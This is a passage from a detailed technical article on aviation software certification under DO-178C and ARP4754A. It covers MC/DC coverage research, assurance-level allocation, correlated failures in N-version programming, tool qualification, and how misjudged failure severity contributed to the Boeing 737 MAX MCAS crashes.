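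Some teams measure coverage directly on the machine code, but Rapita Systems calls it a misconception that this can simply replace source code analysis. Level A always requires some analysis of both, partly because exercising every branch in the machine code may not achieve MC/DC. Compilers often turn a decision into a series of branches, one per condition, and the program skips any condition that can't affect the outcome. For "(A and B) or C", the tests TTF, TFF and FTT exercise every branch in both directions, but MC/DC needs a fourth test because these three don't show that A can change the outcome by itself.

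*Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015) describes coupling analysis and tracing between source and machine code as difficult because few tools supported them, and presents two tools intended to help with them.

### MC/DC on a satellite

Critics in the aviation industry have long complained that MC/DC is expensive and finds few errors, but companies rarely publish their test results. *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion* (Dupuy and Leveson, 2000) therefore studied software for HETE-2, a small scientific satellite that MIT was building for NASA. The software had about 6,000 lines of code and controlled which way the satellite pointed, so a failure could have ended the mission.

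Dupuy and Leveson first tested the software against its specification. They then measured the MC/DC coverage those tests achieved and wrote more tests to fill the gaps. Most of the gaps were in error-handling code, such as code for a failed sensor, which seldom runs in ordinary operation.

Most of the new tests showed that the code worked, but some found mistakes. In one test, a bad magnetometer reading crashed the program. In another case, the programmers had changed how the software recorded whether the satellite's solar paddles were open, but parts of the code still looked for the old value. As a result, the software used the wrong figures for the satellite's mass distribution when the paddles were open. The effect was too small to notice in the earlier simulations.

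The coverage work took about 40% of the total testing time. Dupuy and Leveson concluded that a weaker criterion would not have been enough. Their evidence is thin, because they describe only one problem that required MC/DC, and it would have done no damage. Decision coverage could have caught the more important mistake with the paddles. They say this was luck, because the relevant expression contained an "or". Decision coverage could have missed the mistake if the expression had contained an "and" instead.

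The satellite's code was also poorly suited to showing a difference between decision coverage and MC/DC, because the two are the same for decisions with only one condition, and only 11% of its decisions had more than one. The study is good evidence that measuring coverage helps teams find mistakes, but much weaker evidence for the step from Level B to Level A, which researchers have also examined through static analysis of code at the two levels. The study also did not test whether spending the same extra time on more tests from the specification would have found as many errors.

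### Tests that a tool generates for coverage

Gay, Staats and colleagues, in *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, studied what happens when a tool generates tests to achieve coverage. They used seven systems: four avionics systems from Rockwell Collins, a NASA model of a space shuttle docking with the International Space Station, and two parts of a medical infusion pump.

For each system, Gay and colleagues made 250 faulty versions, each with one small change, such as a wrong operator. They used a tool to generate tests that achieved as much MC/DC as possible, removed redundant tests, and compared the rest with random tests of the same total length. They also tried using coverage as a check instead of a target, by generating random tests first and keeping only those that added to MC/DC.

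The table gives the median percentage of faults that each approach found when the researchers checked only the program's outputs. Each approach has its own random comparison because the sets of tests differed in length.

| System | Generated for MC/DC | Random, same length | Random, selected for MC/DC | Random, same length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight guidance, lateral | 79.8 | 93.4 | 89.7 | 87.7 |
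| Flight guidance, vertical | 59.3 | 78.2 | 81.9 | 76.6 |
| Cockpit display, part 1 | 18.6 | 36.0 | 34.7 | 34.3 |
| Cockpit display, part 2 | 79.8 | 86.0 | 90.9 | 88.1 |
| Shuttle docking | 23.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Infusion pump, main control | 31.6 | 11.3 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Infusion pump, alarms | 40.5 | 14.6 | 15.0 | 14.6 |

The tests generated for MC/DC found fewer faults than random tests did on all four avionics systems. On part 1 of the cockpit display, they achieved 100% MC/DC but found less than a fifth of the faults. They found more faults than random tests did on the three non-avionics systems, where much of the software runs only after a particular sequence of events that random inputs seldom produce. They still found fewer than half the faults in those systems.

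Gay and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to the tool, which does just enough to satisfy the criterion. Its tests are often only one or two steps long and leave most inputs at their default values. A fault may produce a wrong value inside the program without affecting an output. The researchers also tried a stricter criterion, observable MC/DC, which requires that each condition's effect can reach something the tester checks. On part 1 of the cockpit display, this raised the share of faults found from 18.6% to 90.5%. When the researchers checked only outputs, tests generated for observable MC/DC found more faults than random tests on all seven systems, but they are harder to generate and require more resources.

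Selecting random tests to satisfy modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) produced small gains on the avionics systems and almost none on the others. This suggests, at least, that coverage does little harm when testers use it as a check.

The infusion pump also had earlier versions with real faults. In the main control software, 1.8% of tests generated for MC/DC failed, compared with 27.3% of random tests. There was little difference in the alarm software. Many of the real faults were omissions, such as missing handling for simultaneous requests to start and cancel an infusion. As with the missing C, no measure of the existing code could have required tests of these features.

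### When coverage becomes the target

A defender of DO-178C can reply that the standard doesn't allow the way these experiments produced their tests. Teams must write tests from the requirements and measure coverage afterwards, whereas the experiments generated tests from the code or at random. We therefore can't tell from the results how many faults a good set of requirements-based tests would find.

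Gay and colleagues argue that measuring coverage only afterwards "relies on the honesty of the tester" and that the standard doesn't require it. They seem to be wrong about the standard, because its objectives require coverage by requirements-based tests, and the supporting information explicitly rules out tests based on the code. But they are probably right that the rule is hard to enforce. A tester can look up which lines the tests missed, find inputs that reach them, and link the new test to the closest low-level requirement. One will usually fit, since low-level requirements are detailed enough to write code from. The finished test may look exactly like one written from the requirement.

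Such a test may still be useful if the tester works out the expected result from the requirement. With the stray "not", for example, TFT and TFF would fail no matter why the tester chose them. But choosing inputs only because they increase coverage can produce weak tests, even when the expected results are correct. Gay and colleagues judged every test against the correct version of the program, and the tests generated for MC/DC still did badly on the avionics systems.

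Programmers can also make coverage easier to achieve by rearranging the code. Suppose they split the pump decision in two, storing the result of "B or C" as "low" and then running the pump if "A and low" is true. The program behaves as before, but three tests, TTF, TFF and FFT, now achieve MC/DC on both decisions. None of them shows that a low right tank can make the pump run. *The Effect of Program and Model Structure* (2014) reports that measuring MC/DC on simply structured code reduces both the cost of testing and the number of faults found. The lower cost gives developers an incentive to write code this way.

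A programmer may have good reasons for splitting a decision, so simple code isn't evidence of cheating. Dupuy and Leveson noticed, however, that the satellite's programmers had replaced complex decisions with chains of simple ones. This made MC/DC easier to achieve, but it also made the code harder to read and more prone to errors.

Recent work is making MC/DC easier to measure and to target. *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection* (2025) concerns support for MC/DC in a free and widely used compiler, which should help teams that can't afford specialist tools. *An Efficient Algorithm for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test cases* (2025) is about generating the smallest sets of tests. Small sets are quick to run, but as the misplaced brackets show, one set can catch a mistake that another of the same size misses. *EQ-Robin* (2025) generates several minimal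 sets for the same decision, and running more than one would make the result depend less on luck.

An authority that suspects a team of writing tests just to raise coverage could ask how much coverage the requirements-based tests achieved before anyone saw the gaps, and what the team did about each gap. If the team corrected some requirements and removed some dead code, it was probably using coverage as a check. If it only added tests, the final figure of 100% deserves less trust.

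## How does a level pass to components, tools and reused software?

A safety assessment first assigns a level to a function, such as supplying the engines with fuel. Engineers then divide the function among items, the pieces of hardware and software that help to implement it. Under ARP4754A, the 2010 edition of the guidelines for developing aircraft and their systems, the function's level governs the work on its requirements and on how its parts fit together, while each item gets its own level. For software, the item level is the DO-178C level.

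An item normally takes the level of the most demanding function it serves, as Blanquart, Bieber and colleagues explain in *Similarities and dissimilarities between safety levels and security levels* (2012). If engineers underestimate how severe a function's failure could be, as they did on the 737 MAX, every item that serves it can end up with too low a level.

The current edition, ARP4754B, keeps the core principles, according to Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*. But *ARP4754A 🡢 ARP4754B*, from the training company AFuzion, lists level assignment among the changes, so the details below apply to ARP4754A.

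### When one failure is not enough

Some failure conditions occur only if several things go wrong together. ARP4754A uses the term "functional failure set" for the function or item, or group of functions or items, whose malfunction leads to a failure condition. The set has one member if a single computer can cut off fuel to the engines by itself, and two if that happens only when the computer and its backup both malfunction.

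Independent members of a set may have lower levels than a single member would need on its own. *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels* (Beland, 2008) presents the options from a draft of ARP4754A on behalf of the committee writing it.

| Failure condition | Single member, or members not independent | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | One at A, others at least C | Two at B, others at least C |
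| Hazardous | B | One at B, others at least D | Two at C, others at least D |
| Major | C | One at C, others by their own effects | Two at D, others by their own effects |
| Minor | D | One at D, others by their own effects | All by their own effects |

The "others" in the first two rows must also meet the level their individual effects require. Engineers often call assigning a lower level "downgrading", a name that Blanquart and colleagues consider misleading. The purpose is to recognise that an item may need less assurance when something independent protects against its failure, not to give it less than it needs.

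The draft required designers to stay in the same row of the table, however many times they divided a function. Any division of a Level A function must therefore include at least one member at A or two at B, and the work of integrating the members also stays at Level A. This rule prevented what Beland jokingly called "DALgebra", the reasoning that if two Bs make an A and two Cs make a B, then four Cs should make an A. Certification authorities had worried that applicants would combine the options this way.

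In *DALculus*, Bieber, Delmas and Seguin turned the allocation rules into a formal theory and built a tool to help safety specialists check or optimise an allocation.

### One catastrophic failure, two items

Suppose a controller moves fuel between the tanks, and a silent loss of that transfer would be catastrophic. The designers add a monitor with its own sensors. When the engines' feed tanks run low, the monitor opens a valve that lets fuel flow to the engines. The engines now starve only if the controller stops transferring fuel and the monitor also fails to open the valve.

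| Controller | Monitor | Permitted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, B or C | Yes | One item is at A and the other is at least C |
| B or C | A | Yes | One item is at A and the other is at least C |
| B | B | Yes | Two items are at B |
| B | C | No | Neither is at A, and only one is at B |
| C | B or C | No | Neither is at A, and at most one is at B |
| A | D | No | The second item must be at least C |

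Rushby's *Aircraft Software Certification* gives the example of a Level C system with a Level A monitor. This can be worthwhile because the monitor may be much simpler than the system it checks. The designers might even replace the monitor with a mechanical float valve. If engineers can fully test or analyse such a simple part, ARP4754A lets them treat it as equivalent to Level A.

Other failure conditions may rule out a permitted combination. Suppose the controller could also pump so much fuel into one wing that the pilots lost control. The monitor checks only the feed tanks, so it wouldn't prevent this. The controller would be the only member of that failure set and would have to be Level A. If the monitor could cause a hazardous condition by opening its valve at the wrong time, it would need at least Level B.

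The applicant must also justify the claim that the items are independent. There are two kinds of independence that matter here:

- Functional independence means that the functions have different requirements, so one wrong or misunderstood requirement can't defeat both. If the controller and the monitor both rely on the same wrong figure for the minimum safe quantity of fuel, they lack it.
- Item development independence means that the items have different designs. This protects against shared mistakes in the software or hardware, and against errors from a shared programming language or design tool.

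Putting the two items in different parts of the airplane doesn't justify lower levels, since both could still contain the same design mistake. Separating the developers from the testers doesn't justify them either. What the applicant can show determines where the options apply:

| Independence shown | Functions | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Neither kind | A | A |
| Functional only | May use the options | Shared items stay at A |
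| Item development only | A | May use the options |
| Both kinds | May use the options | May use the options |

Even with both kinds, the levels can combine badly. Suppose the controller's function is at Level A but its software is at C, while the monitor's function is at C but its software is at A. The two functions pair an A with a C, as do the two pieces of software, so each pairing looks acceptable on its own. But a mistake in the monitor's requirements could coincide with a mistake in the controller's software, and both were developed only to Level C. Beland advises applicants to check for such combinations and reconsider the levels if they find one.

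### Do two Bs really equal an A?

The rules for combining levels resemble a probability calculation but are not based on one. Each level's target applies to a failure condition, not to software, so it can't be used as the probability that an item fails in a given hour. The rules are also stricter than such a calculation would be. Two independent Level B items would fail together with probability 10⁻⁷ × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻¹⁴, far below the catastrophic limit of 10⁻⁹. Two independent Level C items would also meet the limit, at 10⁻¹⁰, but the rules forbid that combination.

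It also assumes that the items fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify this assumption for separately written programs at the very low failure rates that matter. They also consider the subjective arguments for independence too weak to treat it as an axiom.

Defenders of the rules reply that a level was meant to express confidence that developers have found and corrected their mistakes, not to represent a failure rate. Beland lists improperly linking probabilities to levels among the problems the committee wanted to fix. According to *Perspectives on Probabilistic Assessment of Systems and Software*, most industries' safety standards make a similar division, combining probabilistic evidence about random hardware failures with deterministic evidence about software.

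The distinction is still contentious. EASA's *Comment-Response Document 2016-07* (2017) records a dispute over a proposal to add development assurance to the safety objectives in its guidance. EASA reasoned that an objective such as "extremely improbable" translates into a level of confidence, such as Level A. Airbus objected that assigning a level is not a safety objective, and Boeing warned that readers might link a level to the probability of failure. EASA withdrew the proposal, but it still accepts that designers can take credit for a system's architecture.

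The reply explains why there is no calculation but doesn't fully answer the criticism. A designer who replaces one Level A item with two Level B items expects one to work when the other doesn't, and that expectation is a claim about probability even if nobody quantifies it.

Rushby offers a probabilistic argument for monitors. A simple monitor might be perfect, meaning it will never cause a safety failure. Whether it is perfect doesn't depend on how reliable the main system is, so confidence in the monitor can multiply the reliability of the whole, though designers must also consider false alarms. The argument supports a Level C controller with a simple Level A monitor much better than it supports two complex Level B programs, neither of which is likely to be perfect.

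### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. It studied N-version programming, in which several programs written from the same specification run in parallel and the system uses the majority answer.

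Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities write the same program in Pascal without discussing it with one another. The program used radar data and 15 mostly geometric conditions to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have filtered out the same mistakes from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared the 241 results for each input with those of a trusted reference program.

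Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs.

Some programs would fail on the same input by chance even if their failures were independent. If program i fails with probability pᵢ, the probability that none fails is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇).

The probability that two or more programs fail together is 1 minus the probability that none fails (P₀) and the probability that exactly one fails. If the programs failed independently, this would happen on about 127 inputs in a million, according to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson observed 1,255 such inputs, about 100 standard deviations more than expected. On two of them, eight programs failed at once.

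About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For instance, more than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is 0. Four others assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which isn't true when the computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had revised after problems in an earlier experiment. Programmers from different universities still had failures in common.

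Supporters of N-version programming blamed the results on poor development methods. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a NASA-led group had reached the same conclusion with 20 other programs. They added that they had rejected only the assumption that versions fail independently, not N-version programming. In their experiment, single programs failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, while groups of three that voted on the output failed on about 40. That was a large improvement, but if the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on only about one input per million.

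Better testing may remove some correlated faults. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports 61 faults in 20 programs, of which fewer than 12% were correlated. Most of the correlated faults were trivial and easy to detect with proper testing. The two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems as the programmers. The systems wrote 69 programs in three languages, and 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many made the same mistake of computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them.

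Changing the language or the AI system did not remove the shared failures. Of the 146 pairs in different languages where both programs had at least one failure, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. But one very bad program caused more than half of all the individual failures, and outvoting it accounted for much of the benefit.

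These results matter most when an applicant can show only item development independence. The rules then allow two Level B programs that implement the same requirements, which is close to what both experiments tested. The requirements must still meet Level A, but many of the shared mistakes arose after the programmers received the specification. Beland says the options were not meant to endorse N-version programming. The experiments give designers a good reason to prefer a different kind of protection, such as a monitor with its own function, over a second program that does the same job.

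### Sharing a computer

On older aircraft, each major function typically had its own computers. Modern aircraft often run many functions on shared computers and networks, which is called integrated modular avionics. This saves equipment, but a fault in one program can affect another in new ways.

Suppose the Level A fuel controller shares a computer with a Level D program that records maintenance data. A mistake in the recorder could overwrite the stored fuel quantity, or the recorder could use so much processor time that the controller reads its sensors too late. Either would make the controller fail even if its own code had no errors. Partitioning prevents this by restricting each program to its own memory and share of processor time.

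AdaCore's *What is DO-178B?* explains that components may have different levels only if the developer can show that they don't interfere with each other. Without that evidence, the recorder would also have to meet Level A, because a mistake in it could contribute to the same catastrophe.

The partitioning must be trustworthy. Rushby notes that it has to keep working even when the hardware that provides it develops a random fault. Configuration data can also be a problem, since it may take hundreds of thousands of lines to set up a shared platform. Developers must show that each function works both alone and alongside everything else on a fully loaded computer.

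Partitioning also doesn't make two items fully independent. If the fuel controller and its monitor ran in separate partitions on one computer, a design error in that computer could still disable both.

### When a tool needs its own assurance

Developers use tools to write, compile and check code, and a faulty tool can undermine their evidence. If a tool eliminates, reduces or automates required work and nobody verifies its output, DO-178C requires the team to qualify it, which means showing that it is reliable enough for its purpose. A companion document, DO-330, contains the objectives for tool qualification.

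Compilers usually don't need qualification, because the team tests the compiled program. Rushby points out that a qualified compiler might let a team replace some of that testing with analysis of the source code. Qualifying one would be very demanding, since a mistake in the compiler could put an error directly into the aircraft's software.

There are five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The table follows the correspondence that the FAA gives for older tools.

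| Software level | Tool that could insert an error | Checking tool that also justifies skipping other work | Other checking tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

For example, a program that generates the fuel controller's code from a diagram would need TQL-1 if nobody checked the code. A tool that measures test coverage could miss a gap but couldn't introduce a mistake into the code, so TQL-5 would be enough. A tool that looks for possible divisions by zero would need TQL-4 for Level A or B software if the team also used its results to justify dropping other checks.

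The middle category is new in DO-178C. DO-178B treated all verification tools alike, so a team could rely on a lightly qualified tool for more than its original purpose. A team that updates older software and wants to declare it equivalent to DO-178C should therefore requalify any existing verification tool that now needs TQL-4.

### Using old software in a new aircraft

Before a manufacturer reuses approved software in a new aircraft, the FAA expects it to examine the software's service history and plan how to resolve any known problems that could affect safety in the new installation. The manufacturer then compares the software's existing level with the level required in the new aircraft. If the existing level is high enough and the software needs no changes, the original approval can support the new one.

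The required level can rise even if the code stays the same. Suppose a fuel controller was Level C on an aircraft whose pilots could easily move fuel by hand, but is Level A on a new type whose pilots couldn't do so in time. The team would have to extend its tests to achieve MC/DC, and other people would have to repeat many of the original reviews, because Level C doesn't require independent verification. The team's tools might also need a stricter qualification level.

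If the team changes the software, it must do a change impact analysis to identify what the change could affect and what to verify again. ARP4754B also requires a formal change category for every modification, according to Jama Software.

Suppliers of common components, such as operating systems and communication software, can reuse some of their evidence from one aircraft to another under a separate FAA circular, AC 20-148. But the FAA certifies only complete aircraft or engines, and an incident that Rushby describes shows why. False signals from the thrust reversers, which help an airplane slow down after landing, caused the slats to retract during take-off. Slats are surfaces on the front of the wing that help it produce lift at low speed. An engineer examining the slat software alone would have had little reason to consider such a signal.

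## What happens when the severity of a failure is misjudged?

Most of the demands described so far follow from one early judgement about how bad a failure would be. If the assessment team misjudges the severity, the error carries through to the design, the software and the tests. The table shows how much depends on the choice of class.

| | Major | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable average probability per flight hour | About 10⁻⁵ or less | About 10⁻⁷ or less | About 10⁻⁹ or less |
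| May a single failure cause it? | Yes, if rare enough | Yes, if rare enough | No, with narrow exceptions |
| Software level | C | B | A |
| Objectives in DO-178C | 62 | 69 | 71 |
| Verification objectives that require independence | 0 | 13 | 25 |
| Strictest structural coverage | Statement | Decision | MC/DC |

Later checks are unlikely to catch a misjudged severity, as with any bad requirement. A reviewer of Level C code has little reason to ask whether it should have been Level A. The best-documented example is MCAS, a flight control function on the Boeing 737 MAX.

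### Why Boeing added MCAS

The 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017, is an updated 737 with larger engines. The engines changed how the airplane handled at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The control column must not become easier to pull as an airplane approaches a stall, when the wing loses lift. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigation of the first MAX crash, Boeing's early tests and analysis suggested that the airplane might not meet the handling requirements.

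Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function in the flight control computers. When the angle of attack passed a threshold with the autopilot off and the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The original version was for tight turns at high speed and could move the stabilizer at most 0.6 degrees. According to KNKT, Boeing also needed MCAS to make the MAX handle enough like its predecessor that pilots could switch without simulator training.

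### Four seconds to respond

In late 2012, Boeing assessed the effects of MCAS activating when it shouldn't. Pilots in an engineering simulator dealt with a stabilizer that moved by the full 0.6 degrees. Boeing also considered a movement lasting three seconds. It rated both failure conditions as major in normal flight.

The rating depended on how Boeing assumed pilots would respond. It expected them to easily recognise the movement, pull back to hold the nose up, and promptly use the electric trim switches to move the stabilizer back. If the movement continued, it expected them to follow a memorised procedure that includes cutting off the stabilizer's electric trim. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, these assumptions were consistent with FAA regulations and guidance.

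The guidance told test pilots how long to wait before responding to a malfunction, often one second to recognise it and three more to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, explains how this became a design assumption. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move

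0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees,

which a pilot should have been able to overcome.

The review team found no studies to support the four-second figure. The three-second reaction time dates from decades ago, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A test pilot also knows which failure is coming, whereas an airline crew doesn't expect one. A NASA study of airline pilots found substantially longer response times, even for events the pilots expected.

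Boeing also left the cause of the failure, a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, out of the simulator sessions and moved the stabilizer directly. A faulty sensor would also set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, as well as the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The pilots in the simulator therefore had a much simpler problem to solve than a real crew would.

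Boeing did rate unintended activation as hazardous in more extreme flight conditions, which an airplane seldom enters. To meet the target of 10⁻⁷, it took credit for a probability of only 10⁻³ that the airplane would be in those conditions. The failure itself then needed a probability of no more than

10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴.

The review team objected that the 10⁻³ figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests and was not meant for this kind of calculation.

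### From 0.6 degrees to 2.5

Flight tests showed that the MAX also needed help at low speeds, where the stabilizer has to move further to have the same effect. In March 2016, Boeing raised the limit at those speeds to 2.5 degrees per activation. Two uncorrected activations could now push the stabilizer to its physical limit of 4.2 degrees nose down.

Boeing reconsidered the classification and left it at major, reasoning that the high-speed case was still the most severe and had barely changed. KNKT's account of the low-speed testing is inconsistent. KNKT repeats Boeing's statement that a simulator evaluation rated the low-speed case as minor, but writes in its own analysis that Boeing never simulated the full 2.5 degrees. Boeing's engineers and test pilots also discussed repeated activations and decided that several would be no worse than one, because the flight crew would correct each one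 before the next.

Boeing didn't update the formal safety assessment to match. The review team found that the assessment stopped at revision C of the requirements, which covered only high speeds, while the FAA certified the airplane with revision E. Some FAA staff had heard about MCAS in briefings, but the agency's specialists could not have learned from the certification documents how far it could now move the stabilizer.

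### Why one sensor was enough

The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. KNKT notes that Boeing could have considered using both, but the "major" classification did not require it. The classification also did not require a fault tree analysis, which traces an unwanted event back to its possible causes, or a failure modes and effects analysis, which examines what happens when each part fails. The second analysis would have shown that one bad sensor could activate MCAS.

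KNKT also estimates how often the sensors failed. By the first crash, about 250 MAX aircraft had each flown some 2,000 hours, for a total of 500,000 flight hours. Each aircraft has two sensors, so there was one failure in a million sensor hours, a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. This rate meets the target for a major condition but not for a hazardous one.

However, a single failure isn't enough to estimate a failure rate reliably. KNKT reports that the whole 737 fleet had 25 stick shaker activations, most of them caused by sensor failures, in more than 240 million flight hours. That is about 10⁻⁷ per hour, so a design that relied on one sensor might have been acceptable even under a hazardous classification. A catastrophic classification would have ruled out that design regardless of the sensor's failure rate.

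### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX left Denpasar with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem, although the design assumed four seconds. They then cut off the electric trim and flew on to Jakarta.

The next morning, another crew flew the same airplane on flight 610. When MCAS first activated, the captain pulled back within two seconds but did not use the trim switches until the stabilizer had been moving for ten. MCAS later activated more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully correct the last few movements. Holding the nose up eventually took more than 100 pounds of force, above the regulatory limit of 75. The airplane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

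On 10 March 2019, the left sensor's reading on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after takeoff, 59 degrees above the right one. According to the NTSB's account, which uses preliminary data, the crew cut off the electric trim, but the stabilizer was still out of position, so they had to keep pulling back on the control column. They later appear to have restored the electric trim, and MCAS activated again. The plane crashed, killing all 157 people aboard.

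### What the classification explains

The software met its requirements. It lowered the nose when the sensor reading was high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off. If the pilots used the trim switches and the reading stayed high, it waited five seconds and lowered the nose again. Level A tests would have confirmed that the code did this correctly. MC/DC, which can show that a high reading affects the outcome, can't detect that the reading is false. A more severe classification would have helped mainly by changing the system around the code, especially the number of sensors.

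The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) argues that MCAS did not meet its own design requirements. Those requirements covered how the airplane should behave, including that MCAS should not interfere with the pilots' flying. A program can meet its more detailed requirements even when the airplane fails to meet these broader ones.

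Misclassification was one of several causes. On the Lion Air airplane, the replacement sensor was misaligned, and an engineer's photographs of the installation test showed a different aircraft. The captain of the earlier flight did not report the stick shaker or the use of the cutout switches. The investigators also faulted the pilots and a Florida company that supplied a component (Anchorage Daily News, *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification*, 2019). Boeing had removed MCAS from the draft operating manual, so the crews had little chance of recognising it.

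The House investigation also blamed production pressure, concealment and the conflicts of interest in delegated oversight. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*, the committee's Republicans did not endorse it. The findings about classification have broader support, since KNKT, the NTSB and the review team all found that Boeing's assumptions about pilots did not match what happened. The classification largely explains why one false sensor reading could put an airplane in such danger, though not why the sensors gave false readings.

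### Why an applicant might choose a lower class

A lower severity class means fewer analyses, less backup equipment and cheaper software. The applicant proposes the class, and the authority reviews it. This would be hard to arrange differently because the applicant knows the design best, but it means that the company judging a failure's severity also pays more if it classifies the failure as severe. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that competition from Airbus's A320neo led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule.

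Boeing's major rating followed from assumptions that the FAA's guidance allowed, so it doesn't show that Boeing was trying to save money. But a company under pressure has little reason to question a convenient assumption, especially late in a programme, when a more severe rating could mean new hardware and a delay. The review team had the impression that Boeing used its hazard assessments to document a design it had already chosen, when the assessments should have helped shape it.

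The rules for updated aircraft made a fresh assessment less likely. An applicant had to examine each change and the areas it affected. MCAS did not affect the angle-of-attack sensors, which were the same as on the previous 737, but the sensors did affect MCAS, and the rules did not clearly cover that case. The review team recommended that applicants also examine "areas affecting a change". The way a company describes a change matters too. According to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*, the House committee found that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification to an existing system.

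### When the class is too high

A team can also overrate a failure's severity. Suppose it classifies the loss of a maintenance data recorder as catastrophic when it is minor. The developers must then meet 71 objectives instead of 26 and achieve MC/DC, but the flight is no safer, because losing the recorder would not endanger it.

Overrating a failure's severity takes up attention as well as money. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 24 engineers for all of the company's airliner programmes. The review team also found that certification involved so many small details that people could lose sight of the whole airplane. If every function is at Level A, the level no longer helps anyone decide what to examine most closely. Overrating can also discourage useful additions, since a manufacturer might leave out an optional warning if its software would cost as much to develop as flight control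 software.

Focusing on the most severe failure can hide a more likely one. Boeing had analysed the loss of one angle-of-attack sensor combined with a false reading from the other, and judged it potentially catastrophic but acceptable because two independent failures were so improbable. Boeing did not update this analysis when it added MCAS, because the analysis already covered the worst case. As a result, it missed how dangerous a false reading from just one sensor had become.

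Choosing the higher class is still reasonable when the evidence is unclear, since underrating a failure can kill people. But the team should first try to settle the question, for example by testing how pilots respond when the failure surprises them.

### Reforms and their standing in 2026

The FAA allowed the MAX to return to service in November 2020. Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once for each high reading. In December, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addressed several of the failures described above:

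- The FAA must write rules requiring applicants to assess significant changes to existing designs, using realistic pilot response times, and to update the assessment if the design changes again.
- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can alter the flight path without a pilot's command.
- For critical design features, the FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates review of the safety assessment.

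The rules on safety assessment changed more slowly. The review team had urged the FAA to adopt an advisory group's 2001 recommendations, and the agency did so in the 2024 rule and circular described earlier. The NTSB had also asked for tested methods of predicting how pilots respond. Applicants could use such methods to decide how late a response might be, since the circular now expects them to allow for late responses.

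Another 2024 rule requires aircraft manufacturers to run safety management systems, which are formal programmes for finding and controlling risks. Existing manufacturers have until May 2027 to comply. The FAA's 2011 circular on developing aircraft systems is still active in 2026, although the review team asked the agency in 2019 to revise it. The applicant still proposes the severity of each failure condition.

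## How much more does each level cost?

A company's temptation to choose a lower severity class depends partly on how much each level costs. Companies seldom publish what they spend, and most of the public figures come from firms that sell training, tools or engineering services for certification. Depending on which figures we use, raising a program from Level D to Level B multiplies its cost by about 1.5, 2.2 or 3.2.

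### Three estimates of the same step

The lowest estimate comes from Hilderman, in *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits*. Hilderman co-founded the training company AFuzion, which also sells "gap analyses" of how far a client's existing process falls short of the standard. The baseline is medium-quality financial or consumer software from a company at Level 2 or 3 of CMMI, a five-step scale of how disciplined a development process is. Level D costs 15% more than this baseline, and Level C costs 35% more than Level D. Solcept's *What is the Development Effort?*, a collection of estimates from an engineering firm that develops safety-critical products, reports Hilderman's figure for the next step as 10%. The step from D to B is therefore

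1.35 × 1.10 ≈ 1.5.

Hilderman calls the remaining difference between B and A "quite minor".

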